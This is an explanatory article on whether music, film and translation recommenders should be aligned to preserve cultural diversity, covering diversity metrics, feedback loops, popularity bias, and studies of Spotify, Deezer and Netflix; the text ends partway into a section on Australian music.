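# Should AI that recommends, selects and translates cultural works be aligned to preserve cultural diversity?

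## What a recommender can be aimed at, and what cultural diversity means

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as songs, films or books, for a particular user. Spotify, Netflix and the Russian service Yandex Music all use such systems, so two subscribers to the same service usually see different selections. The technique goes back to the "collaborative filtering" programs of the 1990s, which found people with similar histories and suggested to each what the others had liked. Many of today's systems are large neural networks, some of them built on the kind of language model used in chatbots. AI also does a growing share of the translation of novels and television series, which affects what people can read or watch.

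Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues (2023) write in *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production* that record companies, radio stations and shops selected music long before recommenders did. On their account, the supply of works has since grown enormously, selection has become personal, and computers have taken over much of the choosing. They add that the hit parades of the 1950s to the 2000s immensely favoured popular records, and that they could find no systematic comparison of the old system with the new one.

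Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals it ought to pursue. For a music recommender, the first difficulty is deciding whose goals those are. Listeners, the company and musicians all have goals, and arguably so does a public that wants its languages and traditions to still have an audience in fifty years.

### One recommendation from start to finish

Suppose a person tells a Yandex smart speaker to play something, without naming an artist, a genre or a mood. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe a sequence that many large services share:

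1. The service starts from its catalogue: every item it holds, minus whatever moderation has removed.
2. A fast, rough filter picks candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand items.
3. A slower model gives each candidate a score, usually a prediction of how this user will respond to it.
4. The service puts the highest scores first. Many systems then re-rank, which means reordering the list so that it also meets a second goal, such as a mix of topics or sources.
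5. The user plays, skips or likes what comes up, and the service logs the response.

Candidate selection is easy to overlook. In the textbook version, which appears in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), the system represents the user and every item as lists of numbers, f(u) and f(i), and keeps the items that lie close enough to the user:

C(u) = {i ∈ I : sim(f(u), f(i)) ≥ τ}

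Here, I is the catalogue, sim measures similarity and τ is a threshold. A song in a language that the user has never played may well fail this test, and re-ranking cannot then recover it.

Yandex recently combined the stages into one model, which replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and the rankers behind them, according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026). The model takes in up to 8,192 of the user's past events, generates short codes that stand for tracks, and scores the tracks that match those codes. The scores derive from a larger "teacher" model, which learned from a year of logs to rank tracks the user liked highest, followed by those merely played, those skipped and those disliked. Half of users' new responses reach the live model within 45 minutes, and nearly all within an hour. Recommendations thus shape the choices that train the next recommendations, a cycle known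 as a feedback loop.

### The target sits in the score

None of these steps determines what the score should predict. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) gives watch time, likes, purchase value and hours of play as examples, and services commonly blend several. The choice changes the list even when the user, the catalogue and the data stay the same. In an invented example, half the people shown one film start it, but they give up after 20 minutes on average. Only a fifth of those shown a second film start it, but they stay for 100 minutes. A score that predicts clicks puts the first film on top (0.5 against 0.2), while one that predicts minutes watched puts the second on top (0.2 × 100 = 20 minutes, against 0.5 × 20 = 10).

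The services describe their aim in terms of the individual. Spotify says in a guide updated in March 2026 that it aims to connect everyone with "what they love" and help them discover something new. It calls the listener's "taste profile" the most important input. Netflix estimates how likely a member is to enjoy each title. The aim of giving each user what that user wants is the preference target.

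No service can observe what a user wants, though, so it uses engagement as a stand-in, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, plays, watch time and subscription renewal. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people may reply to a post because it angers them, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. A service can therefore miss the preference target while its engagement numbers rise. An explicit like is better evidence of value than a click. When Yandex tested its new model on live smart-speaker traffic, active users rose by 4.53%, listening time by 6.30% and likes by 11.42%. The likes are decent evidence that people enjoyed the music, but none of the three figures measures whether they heard music from more places or fewer.

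Netflix's engineers try to look beyond short-term engagement. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that aims at "expected long-term member utility", itself a proxy for satisfaction and retention. During training, past viewing events get more weight if they tend to precede a member returning to the service or exploring the catalogue more widely. A second group of weights, set to meet business objectives rather than to reflect members' own tastes, shifts the balance between films, games, live events and podcasts, and between new and old titles. Spotify lets artists and labels mark a song as a priority, which makes it more likely to be recommended, and then charges a commission on the song's streams in the parts of the service where the scheme runs.

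Commercial recommenders already serve goals other than the user's preference, so adding another is ordinary engineering. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) breaks that work into three steps: name the outcome, find a metric for it, and use the metric to change the rankings. One such outcome is the pluralism target, which is to keep many cultures, languages and styles visible and alive, beyond what each user asks for.

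If v(u, i) is how much user u values item i, the preference target is to give each user the list with the highest total v(u, i). For a listener who likes variety, the values can't simply be added, because the third ballad in a row is worth less than the first, but the total still depends only on that listener's tastes and list. The pluralism target adds a term that depends on everybody's lists at once. Stray and colleagues point out that most rankers score items one at a time, whereas the diversity of a single list is a property of the whole set. For the pluralism target, the set includes what a whole population hears.

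A recommender can increase discovery without increasing cultural diversity. Spotify's researchers report in *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) that, in a 21-day live test, a new recommender raised podcast streams outside listeners' habits by 5.4%, and the subset of those streams from shows new to the listener by 14.3%, with no loss of engagement or satisfaction. This is a gain for the preference target, but a show can be new to a listener and still come from the same country, in the same language, as everything else that listener plays. And if a million people discover the same show, the range of shows the population plays may well shrink.

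### Catalogue, exposure and consumption

A service might stock songs in two hundred languages, show the users of one country songs in three, and find that they play songs in one. All three numbers are fair answers to the question of how diverse the service is. The first describes the catalogue. The second describes exposure diversity, the variety of works that the service puts in front of its users, and the third describes consumption. (Hesmondhalgh and colleagues use "exposure diversity" more loosely, for what people select as well as what they encounter, so figures from different studies need checking before anyone compares them.)

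Policy makers have taken up the word discoverability because a work can be in a catalogue and still get little exposure. The word means the likelihood that people will notice a work available online and engage with it. The European Commission's *New study recommends improvements for the discoverability of European cultural content online* (2026) presents it as the critical factor in which works reach an audience. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates how uneven exposure can be with an example of automatic playlist continuation in which 80% of all recommendations go to 10% of the artists.

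That figure alone does not show that the recommender is biased. In the same thesis, close to half of the tracks in playlists that Spotify users made by hand appear only once, so listeners' own choices are uneven too. Popularity bias, in the strict sense, is the tendency to show popular items more than users' tastes warrant, so detecting it requires knowing those tastes as well as the recommendations.

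Research on women in music shows why it matters to measure all the levels. In an experiment described by Hesmondhalgh and colleagues, Eriksson and Johansson (2017) ran 288 automated Spotify accounts. About 80% of the 485 artists that Spotify recommended to them were male, and the account's registered gender made almost no difference. The experimenters could not compare this with the share of men in the catalogue. Aguiar and colleagues (2021), in a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, did examine the catalogue and concluded that women's low share of successful songs on Spotify came mainly from their low share of the songs on offer. Epps-Darling and colleagues (2020), a team that included two Spotify researchers, found that women's share was slightly higher in recommended streams than in those that listeners found for themselves. Those recommendations came partly from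 human editors, so the result does not isolate the software's effect. Still, someone who saw only the 80% figure would probably misjudge where the imbalance starts.

### Diverse in what respect

So far "diverse" has referred to languages in one paragraph and the sex of the artist in another. The broadest official definition, in UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005), does little to narrow the term. The treaty defines cultural diversity as "the manifold ways in which the cultures of groups and societies find expression". Its preamble and articles on national measures are more specific, covering linguistic diversity, domestic works, independent producers, the needs of women, minorities and indigenous peoples, and access to works from other countries.

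These aims can conflict. In a list of twenty songs, each place given to a domestic song is unavailable to a foreign one. A country's largest record company may be better able than any small label to fill a domestic quota. Recommending music from more countries may also do nothing to widen the range of languages. Tofalvy and Koltai (2021) looked at the "related artists" pages of 23 Hungarian metal bands on a streaming service. Bands that sang in English were connected to 12.9 other bands on average, compared with 10 for those that sang in Hungarian. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a service wanting to show foreign listeners more Hungarian music would find it easiest to do so with bands that sing in English.

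Researchers use genre most readily as a dimension of diversity because the labels already exist, but the labels have weaknesses. Genres mean different things in different places, one artist may belong to several, and Hesmondhalgh and colleagues report the criticism that the classifications in music recommenders reflect a Western view of the world's music. If a service filed all West African pop under a single genre, its genre data would show no change when listeners went from hearing five West African styles to hearing one.

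### Four listeners and two kinds of entropy

Once somebody has chosen the categories, the usual way to put a number on variety is Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Each p is the share of plays that goes to one category, and the sum runs over all categories that have any plays. H, measured in bits, is 0 if every play falls in one category. If plays are spread evenly over two categories, H is 1; over four, it is 2; and over eight, it is 3. Raising 2 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally used categories, which is easier to picture.

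Suppose one listener plays only jazz, another only metal, a third only folk and a fourth only rap. Each listener's individual entropy is 0 bits, because p is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. If all four listen the same amount, each genre makes up a quarter of their combined plays, so aggregate entropy is −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits.

A recommender then moves all four listeners to an even split between jazz and rap. Each listener's entropy rises to −2 × ½ × log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The group's plays also split evenly between the two genres, so aggregate entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. Each person now plays two genres instead of one, but the group as a whole plays two instead of four, because no one plays folk or metal any more.

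Individual diversity is the variety within one person's listening, viewing or reading, and aggregate diversity is the variety across everything a whole population takes in. One can rise while the other falls. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, also warns that a high value of one does not imply a high value of the other. When everyone listens the same amount, aggregate entropy equals average individual entropy plus a term for how much listeners differ from one another. In the example, the recommender raises average individual entropy from 0 to 1 but reduces the difference between listeners from 2 to 0, so aggregate entropy falls from 2 to 1.

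*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) makes an equivalent split using variances instead of entropies. Intra-user diversity is the average spread of genres within one person's consumption, and a low value is a filter bubble. Inter-user diversity is the spread of people's averages, and a low value is homogenization. Public complaints about "the algorithm" often confuse the two problems, though a remedy for one may make the other worse.

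The four listeners were not necessarily badly off at 0 bits. *Understanding Musical Diversity via Online Social Media* (2016) found that people who were more "into" music had slightly less diverse tastes, a weak but consistent trend. Some narrow listeners are devoted to what they like. For the pluralism target, they may be the most valuable audience, because a minority style needs people who play little else.

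Averages over users can also be misleading. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a field experiment with podcasts on Spotify, measured the entropy of the categories each person streamed and, separately, the differences between people. Making recommendations more personal brought many new people to podcasts. Average entropy over all users could therefore rise even if existing listeners narrowed their range, so the researchers had to look separately at people who would have streamed podcasts anyway.

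### What the other measures miss

The crudest alternative to entropy is coverage, the share of the catalogue that the system recommends to at least one user. Computer scientists often call this "aggregate diversity", which is easy to confuse with the wider sense above. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) criticises the measure because an item counts in full even if the system recommends it only once. *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* (2017) notes that coverage can mislead badly on a service with far more users than items, since nearly every item will eventually be recommended to someone.

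Concentration is what coverage leaves out, and the standard measure of it is the Gini coefficient, familiar from statistics on income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2n²w̄)

Here wᵢ is the number of plays or recommendations that item i receives, n is the number of items and w̄ is their average. G is 0 when all items receive the same number, and it approaches 1 as one item comes to receive them all. According to the 2017 paper, recommenders produce distributions more unequal than the typical distribution of wealth within a country.

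*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) computes each user's Gini over only the n items that user has consumed. A person who plays one song a hundred times then has a Gini of 0, and so does a person who plays a hundred songs once each. The coefficient measures how evenly plays are spread across those items, not how many items there are, which matters when interpreting the paper's results on individual diversity. If a researcher applies the same convention to a whole population, works that have lost every listener drop out of the calculation.

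List dissimilarity works differently. It takes one recommendation list, measures how unlike each pair of items is, and averages the results. It catches a list of ten near-identical songs that happen to carry different labels. But it stops at the edge of the list: if a service sent the same wonderfully mixed selection to every user on earth, the score would be excellent. For the four listeners, with dissimilarity judged by genre, the measures come out like this:

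| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each listener's plays | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Entropy of all plays together | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Coverage | 4 of 4 genres | 2 of 4 genres |
| Gini of all plays, over all four genres | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gini of all plays, over genres with any plays | 0 | 0 |
| Dissimilarity within a listener's list | 0 | above 0 |

Depending on the row, the recommender has raised diversity, lowered it or left it alone.

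Entropy also ignores how different the categories are. An even split between thrash metal and death metal scores 1 bit, the same as an even split between thrash metal and South Indian classical music. For this reason, the 2016 study of musical taste separates variety (how many genres), balance (how evenly the plays spread) and disparity (how different the genres are). Its preferred index, Rao-Stirling diversity, multiplies the shares of each pair of genres by the distance between them and adds up the results. With a distance of 0.1 between the two kinds of metal and 0.9 between metal and South Indian music, the even splits score 0.05 and 0.45, counting each pair in both directions. This index seems closer to what people mean by diversity, but someone has to choose the distances, and a musicologist in Chennai might choose different ones from an engineer in Stockholm.

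Entropy, coverage and the Gini coefficient also don't measure which categories survive. If the four listeners had ended up with folk and metal instead of jazz and rap, the table's figures for all three would be the same. This matters a lot to anyone who cares about a particular language or tradition, though it matters little to someone who wants variety for its own sake. A service trying to keep Welsh-language songs in circulation will have to count how many it recommends.

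## How learning from past choices changes the range of culture people meet

A service that trains its recommender on last month's plays is training it partly on its own past recommendations. Suppose a new song in Welsh gets a low score because hardly anyone has played it yet:

1. The service shows the song to very few people.
2. Very few people play it, whatever the others would have thought of it.
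3. The log records those few plays, and nothing about the listeners who never came across the song.
4. The next version of the model learns from that log, and the score stays low.

A song that starts with a high score tends to keep it, because the service shows it more often and counts the resulting plays in its favour. A play may reflect the listener's taste, the service's choice of what to show, or both, and the log does not record which. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this problem "algorithmic confounding". A model that treats every play as evidence of taste will tend to overestimate how much people like whatever the service has been showing them.

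### Two equally good songs

The simplest version of the loop has two songs, A and B, that listeners like equally. Each starts with one play. The service sends each new listener to one of the songs, with a probability equal to that song's share of the plays so far, and the listener plays it. Mathematicians call this Pólya's urn.

The first listener is equally likely to get either song. If that listener gets A, then A has two of the three plays, so the next listener gets A with probability 2/3. If that happens, A has three of the four plays, and the probability rises to 3/4.

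Since the songs are equally good, one might expect the shares to drift back to half and half. They don't. After n listeners, every possible split is equally likely. Take any particular order in which k listeners get A and the other n − k get B. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and the result is the same for every such order. There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) of those orders, so the chance that exactly k listeners get A is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. With 1,000 listeners, a split of 500 to 500 is no more likely than 1,000 to 0.

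In the long run, A's share of the plays settles at a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. It is above 90% in a tenth of runs and below 10% in another tenth. So in one run in five, a single song ends with over 90% of the plays, and in half of runs one song ends with over 75%.

A few early listeners determine the outcome of a lopsided run, because each new play moves the shares less than the one before. If the log showed that a million people had listened and 92% of the plays had gone to A, most people would still conclude that A was the better song. If both songs had started with 100 plays instead of one, A's final share would land between 43% and 57% about 95 times in 100.

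If one rule changes, so that the service shows only the song with more plays, a coin toss decides which song the first listener gets, and every later listener gets the same one. In every run, the winning song has 1,001 of the 1,002 plays after 1,000 listeners.

Real listeners also choose for themselves. If half of them ignore the service and pick A or B at random, the leader-only rule settles at a 75% to 25% split, while the proportional rule slowly returns to an even split. The outcome depends on how strongly the service favours whatever is ahead and how many people follow it. Most services put the highest score first, which resembles the leader-only rule, but the scores are personal, so different listeners have different leaders. An example with two songs and identical listeners can't show how personal scores affect a whole catalogue.

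### When people can see what is popular

Listeners often see charts and play counts as well as recommendations. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built artificial song markets and found that information about popularity made success more unequal and harder to predict, much as in the two-song model. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which people both made the works and chose among them.

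The experiment's 1,008 participants worked in 128 separate "markets" of tiny black-and-white images. Each participant looked at up to twelve recent images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the result to the market. In half of the markets, participants could also see how often earlier participants had picked each image. After 60 rounds, those markets were less diverse than the others on all three of the experimenters' measures: how closely the images were related by descent, how many pixels differed, and how much the images differed according to a computer-vision model. Success was also more unequal in those markets, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.61 in the others.

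People who saw the counts also made more cautious works. Their odds of turning an image into something fundamentally different were 16% lower. Independent raters found the images in these markets less beautiful and less creative for most of the experiment, but the gap narrowed near the end and may have reversed.

The effect came from the counts alone, because no recommender chose what participants saw. Each participant saw the market's latest images, regardless of popularity. The instructions may have strengthened the effect by telling participants to try to make something that later participants would pick, which gave them a good reason to copy popular images. Professional musicians have a similar reason, but hobbyists may not.

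### Popularity bias

A service can favour popular works even if it never shows users how often they are played, because it has millions of clues about who likes a hit and only a handful about who likes an obscure film. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) models this with three titles: a superstar, a moderately popular title and a niche one. The service tries to identify the title each user would enjoy most, but recommends the superstar when the evidence is too weak.

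Suppose, with invented numbers, that the superstar is the best title for 50% of users, the moderately popular one for 30% and the niche one for 20%. The service correctly identifies 60% of the people who would most enjoy the moderately popular title, but only 20% of those who would most enjoy the niche one. It therefore recommends the moderately popular title to 18% of all users, the niche title to 4% and the superstar to the remaining 78%. Since the superstar is the best title for only 50% of users, the excess of 28 percentage points is popularity bias in the strict sense.

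If better technology raises the two success rates to 80% and 25%, the shares become 24%, 5% and 71%. The bias shrinks, but the moderately popular title gets almost all of the benefit. Few people rank the niche title first, and it still generates too little data for the service to find most of them.

This is a reason to doubt that the loop must end with everybody playing the same few hits. Services keep improving their recommenders while the loop runs, and the improvements may make listening more varied.

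### Simulated users

Ideally, researchers would measure the long-term effects of the feedback loop between recommendations and choices by running the same service for years with and without recommendations. In practice, they usually use simulations.

The best-known early result comes from Fleder and Hosanagar (2009). *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* linked recommenders to rising individual diversity and falling aggregate diversity, as with the four listeners who all ended up playing jazz and rap. Aridor and colleagues attribute the result to popularity bias in classic algorithms. The result shows that one kind of diversity can rise while the other falls, but it is poor evidence about the recommenders of 2026.

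Chaney and colleagues asked whether recommenders make users' choices more alike than their tastes justify. They simulated communities of 100 people with fixed tastes and added ten new items each round. Each person chose one item per round, based on a slightly incomplete idea of what they would enjoy and on the recommender's ordering of the items. The researchers compared a popularity ranking, three kinds of personalised recommender, a random order, and an "ideal" recommender with access to everyone's true tastes. The ideal recommender provides a baseline, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway.

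Overlap between two users was measured as the number of items both had consumed, divided by the number at least one of them had consumed. When the recommenders were trained only once, overlap between similar users rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they were retrained every round, it rose above the ideal and kept growing under every method except random order, with no corresponding gain in users' enjoyment. Ranking by popularity increased the overlap between randomly paired users the most. Users who got the least value from the recommendations tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to that of their nearest neighbour.

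Comparing learning once with learning repeatedly is useful because it isolates the effect of the feedback loop. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to account for confounding both reduced homogenization and raised enjoyment, which also points to the loop as the cause. The sizes of the effects are less reliable, because the recommenders were simple, tastes never changed, and nobody could play a favourite song twice.

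### A newer simulation, and a problem with its headline

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulates a more realistic feedback loop. It starts from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, then simulates two years in which each of eight recommenders is retrained every month. An "adoption rate" sets how often a simulated user picks from a list of 20 recommended items instead of choosing on their own.

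The effect on aggregate diversity depended heavily on the data and the method. On Amazon, raising the adoption rate from 0 to 1 under the SpectralCF recommender increased the Gini coefficient of all purchases from 0.71 to 0.95. As the rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of the most popular item, coffee, rose by 36%, while purchases of an electrical outlet fell by 86%. For three of the eight recommenders, overlap between customers more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption. On Last.fm, the changes were much smaller. One method, ItemKNN, which recommends items that tend to occur together in people's histories, spread plays more evenly both within individuals and across the population.

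The paper's main claim is that individual diversity fell month after month at any fixed rate of adopting recommendations. Heavier users of recommendations had more evenly spread consumption than lighter users at the end of the two years, but the paper calls this apparent gain in individual diversity "illusory" because of the monthly decline.

That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. The decline occurred at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows recommendations, so something else must cause at least part of it. The most likely cause is how the simulated people choose on their own, with 40% of their options drawn from what they have consumed most and another 40% from what is most popular overall. People who choose this way will repeat themselves with or without a recommender. The paper's version of the Gini coefficient is also a weak measure for this purpose,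 because it does not account for how many items a person consumes. For SpectralCF on Last.fm, the paper attributes the apparent gain to people redistributing plays among artists they already listened to. The rise in concentration on Amazon is better evidence of harm from recommendations, because it grew with the adoption rate.

### If tastes and songs adapt

Those simulations leave out the fact that people often come to enjoy a style of music by hearing more of it. Samsun Knight points out that high engagement can therefore mean that a work is excellent, or only that its audience has heard enough of the style to appreciate it. Low engagement is also ambiguous, because the audience may not have heard enough of the style.

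PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring new research suggests* describes two automated curators from Knight's simulation. One uses engagement as a measure of quality, so it overrates works that its own recommendations have made familiar. The other accounts for familiarity but plans only for the short term. According to Knight, even this second curator will try too few unfamiliar works if tastes take longer to develop than the period over which a service judges its results. For example, a two-week test would miss a style that takes listeners three months to like.

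Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, simulate a music market based on a similar idea. They use active inference, a framework from cognitive science, to model listeners whose taste changes with each encounter, depending on the balance between the comfort of the familiar and the reward of the new. Once algorithmic curation in the simulation passes a sharp threshold, it suppresses the diversity of what people listen to. Listeners with more cultural capital (knowledge and experience of the arts) resist this narrowing better. When heavy curation is combined with strong pressure to conform, the variety of music that artists supply also collapses.

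The paper then compares the model with the national music systems of Brazil, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Italy, which it studies through the Sanremo song festival. It looks for features of each system that keep music varied or let a few winners take most of the market. The comparison usefully suggests that the same recommender might do more damage in one country than in another. But the four countries also differ in language, market size, broadcasting and much else, so comparing them can illustrate a threshold but can't show where one lies. To find that out, a researcher would need to follow a real population over years in which the share of listening chosen by algorithms changed.

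Musicians and record companies adapt too. In *Playing to the Algorithm*, Schnidman (2025) estimates a statistical model of Spotify's listeners, its recommendations and rightsholders' release decisions, and calculates what would happen if the recommendations were random. Fewer songs would come out, and consumers would be 4% worse off. Those released would be 33 seconds longer on average and would vary more in length. By this estimate, the current recommender supports more songs, but they are more alike. However, length captures only a small part of musical variety, and no one has tested the prediction by making Spotify's recommendations random.

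### What listening records show

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed around 70 billion streams by more than 100 million paying subscribers over 28 days in July 2019. They used some 850 million playlists to place every song in a mathematical space, where songs that often appear in the same playlists lie close together. They measured a listener's diversity by how widely that person's songs scatter around their average position. Unlike genre entropy, this measure accounts for how different the songs are from one another.

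For the vast majority of subscribers, the songs Spotify selected were less diverse than those they chose themselves. Between July 2018 and July 2019, subscribers whose listening became more diverse also shifted away from Spotify's selections and towards their own playlists and collections.

Anderson and colleagues say they have shown an association between recommendations and narrower listening, not that one causes the other. Someone may turn on a song-based radio station because they want an hour of similar music, and search when they want something different. The diversity of a person's listening also seems fairly stable. People's diversity scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores a month later and 0.56 with their scores after a year, so heavy and light users of recommendations may have differed before Spotify recommended anything to them. "Programmed" listening also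 includes charts and playlists by human editors, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern the software causes.

*Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) examined editors' recommendations separately from the algorithm's. It used data on 51 million plays in 2019 by 8,639 paying subscribers in France to Deezer, another streaming service. The study sorted artists into four groups with equal total plays. The most popular group contained 73 artists, and the least popular more than 166,000.

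| Popularity of artists | Share of plays from Deezer's algorithm | Share from Deezer's editors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 73 | 9% | 8% |
| Next 319 | 16% | 8% |
| Next 1,462 | 18% | 5% |
| All others | 15% | 5% |

Plays came from the algorithm, from editors or from listeners' own selections. The algorithm's plays leaned away from the stars, while the editors' plays leaned towards them. This held broadly across different types of user. People who chose nearly everything themselves repeated songs the most. Only 28% of their plays were songs they had not already played that year, compared with 38% or more among other groups.

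The Spotify study measured how similar the music was, while the Deezer research measured how famous the artists were, so their seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. An afternoon of obscure shoegaze bands who all sound alike is narrow by the first measure and adventurous by the second. The Deezer results are also correlations, so they can't show whether the algorithm led people to lesser-known artists or attracted people who already liked them.

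Hesmondhalgh and colleagues found no systematic comparison between recommenders and the older gatekeepers. Villermet and colleagues provide a partial one by comparing Deezer users' listening with a year of broadcasts from 39 French radio stations. Most stations repeated songs much more than the users did. The artists users played were about as popular as those on a typical station. FIP and France Musique, both publicly funded, repeated songs the least and had more new songs per play than any group of users. Someone who switched from a commercial hit station to Deezer would probably have heard a wider range of songs, while a devoted FIP listener who switched might have heard a narrower one.

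The conference abstract *Algorithmically Created Cultural Tastes* reports that listeners' tastes narrowed over time if they began broad and widened somewhat if they began narrow, which could reconcile the conflicting claims about individuals. But chance alone would produce some of this, because people whose listening is unusually broad or narrow in one period will, on average, be closer to the middle in the next. Only a comparison with similar listeners who did not use recommendations could rule out chance as the explanation.

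### Randomised tests

Random assignment deals with the problem that people who choose to use recommendations differ from those who don't. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports a randomized test on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, each subscriber's home screen included a row of ten podcasts. For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts using the subscriber's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among subscribers of the same gender, age group and country.

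Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average entropy of the categories they played was 11.5% lower than in the comparison group, and an index of how much listeners differed from one another was 6% higher. The two groups of podcast listeners included different kinds of people, which could account for the lower entropy even if nobody's listening narrowed. But the researchers estimated a drop of almost the same size among people who would have played a podcast under either system, so personalisation did narrow some individuals' listening. Entropy was also 3.3% lower for podcasts that people reached through other parts of the app, which suggests that recommendations can influence what people look for.

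In the podcast experiment, each person's listening became narrower and differences between people grew, the opposite of what Fleder and Hosanagar described. In another randomised field experiment, by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), individual diversity stayed the same or rose and aggregate diversity fell, as Fleder and Hosanagar had described. The studies used different algorithms in different settings, and Lee and Hosanagar measured how sales were spread across products, while the podcast experiment measured categories.

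The result of the podcast test also depends on its comparison group, which saw a list of hits instead of personalised recommendations. If everyone of the same age, gender and country sees the same ten hits, almost any personal list will make people differ more. The test also provides little evidence about the feedback loop, because Spotify did not update either group's recommendations during the two weeks, so it covered at most one round of the loop.

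Netflix has supplied the most recent large studies. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million users, who had around 7,000 titles to choose from, and used it to estimate the effect of replacing the company's current recommender:

| Replacement | Engagement | Diversity of consumption |
|---|---|---|
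| Random recommendations | 16% lower | Barely higher |
| The same popular titles for everyone | 12% lower | Much lower |
| Netflix's approach of about ten years earlier | 4% lower | Much lower |

If this is right, the older recommenders that much of the research is based on were considerably worse for diversity than the one Netflix uses now. The estimates come from a model, not from a trial of each replacement. To check the model, Zielnicki and colleagues ran a randomised experiment that made some categories of title more or less visible. The model's predictions about which titles viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. Five of the six authors hold a financial stake in Netflix.

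Aridor and colleagues then tested real improvements to Netflix's recommender. In a 60-day test of 8,559,252 subscribers between February and April 2025, Netflix kept some subscribers on the version in use at the start and gave others each new version as it was released. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted both recommendations and viewing from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones. Recommendations and viewing of the most niche titles changed little, as the three-title model predicts.

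Because Netflix assigned subscribers at random, the improvements almost certainly caused the shift. The result is good evidence that better recommenders don't inevitably concentrate viewing on a few hits. But the test compares a newer recommender with an older one, so it can't show what people would watch if they relied on reviews, friends and television listings. It also doesn't capture the whole feedback loop, because Netflix runs such tests on a small fraction of its members. Everyone else's viewing largely determines which titles become hits, and those hits are in the data for both groups. Popularity is also only one dimension of diversity, and the experiment did not distinguish between a moderately popular Senegalese drama and yet another moderately popular American police series.

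### Who holds the data

Measuring the loop properly would take years of records showing what a service recommended, what people played, and which version of the recommender was running at the time. Only the service has all of these records. A record of plays alone isn't enough, because it omits the works people passed over or never saw.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* cites limited access to proprietary data as a main reason researchers rely on simulation. The paper identifies only two large public datasets that follow people's consumption over time without relying on ratings. One contains purchase histories that 5,027 American Amazon customers volunteered, and the other covers 992 Last.fm users. The paper's simulation used Last.fm data from 2006 to 2008, when Spotify was just starting.

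Companies have commercial reasons to be careful about sharing data. Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify's most diverse listeners were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave than its least diverse, and up to 35 points more likely to move from the free service to a paid one. Any competitor would want the data behind those figures. The podcast paper omits some sample sizes, citing confidentiality.

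As a result, every large study of Spotify, Deezer or Netflix described here has co-authors who worked for the service it studied. Their involvement is no reason to dismiss a randomised test on eight million people. The larger worry is that outsiders can't tell how many similar tests the companies ran and chose not to publish.

Researchers without inside access to a streaming service can create their own accounts and see what it recommends. For the undergraduate thesis *Auditoria de Sistemas de Inteligência Artificial em Plataformas de Streaming*, written at a Brazilian university, Oliveira Júnior (2026) set up four artificial Spotify listeners with mainstream, lo-fi, nostalgic and niche tastes. Spotify's personalised playlists for them had no artists in common, although their genres partly converged. The recommendations also showed signs of popularity bias. The artists recommended to the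 lo-fi listener had 131% more listeners than those in the original profile, and the tracks recommended to the niche listener had 405% more.

This audit found no homogenization across the four profiles, but it deserves much less weight than the studies of millions of users. Four accounts with deliberately contrasting tastes would probably get different playlists even from a recommender that was making ordinary listeners more alike. Spotify also stopped providing some data to outside software during the study, so Oliveira Júnior had to use audience figures from Last.fm instead.

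## Whether recommenders push aside local works

In *Reversing the decline of Australian music*, published by the Australia Institute, a think tank in Canberra, Page and Harrington (2025) studied the 10,000 artists that Australians streamed most in each year from 2021 to 2024, across all the major platforms. Australian artists' share of those streams fell from 12% to 8% over the period, a drop of about 30%. Will Page, the lead author, used to be Spotify's chief economist. He and Harrington attribute much of the decline to recommendation algorithms.

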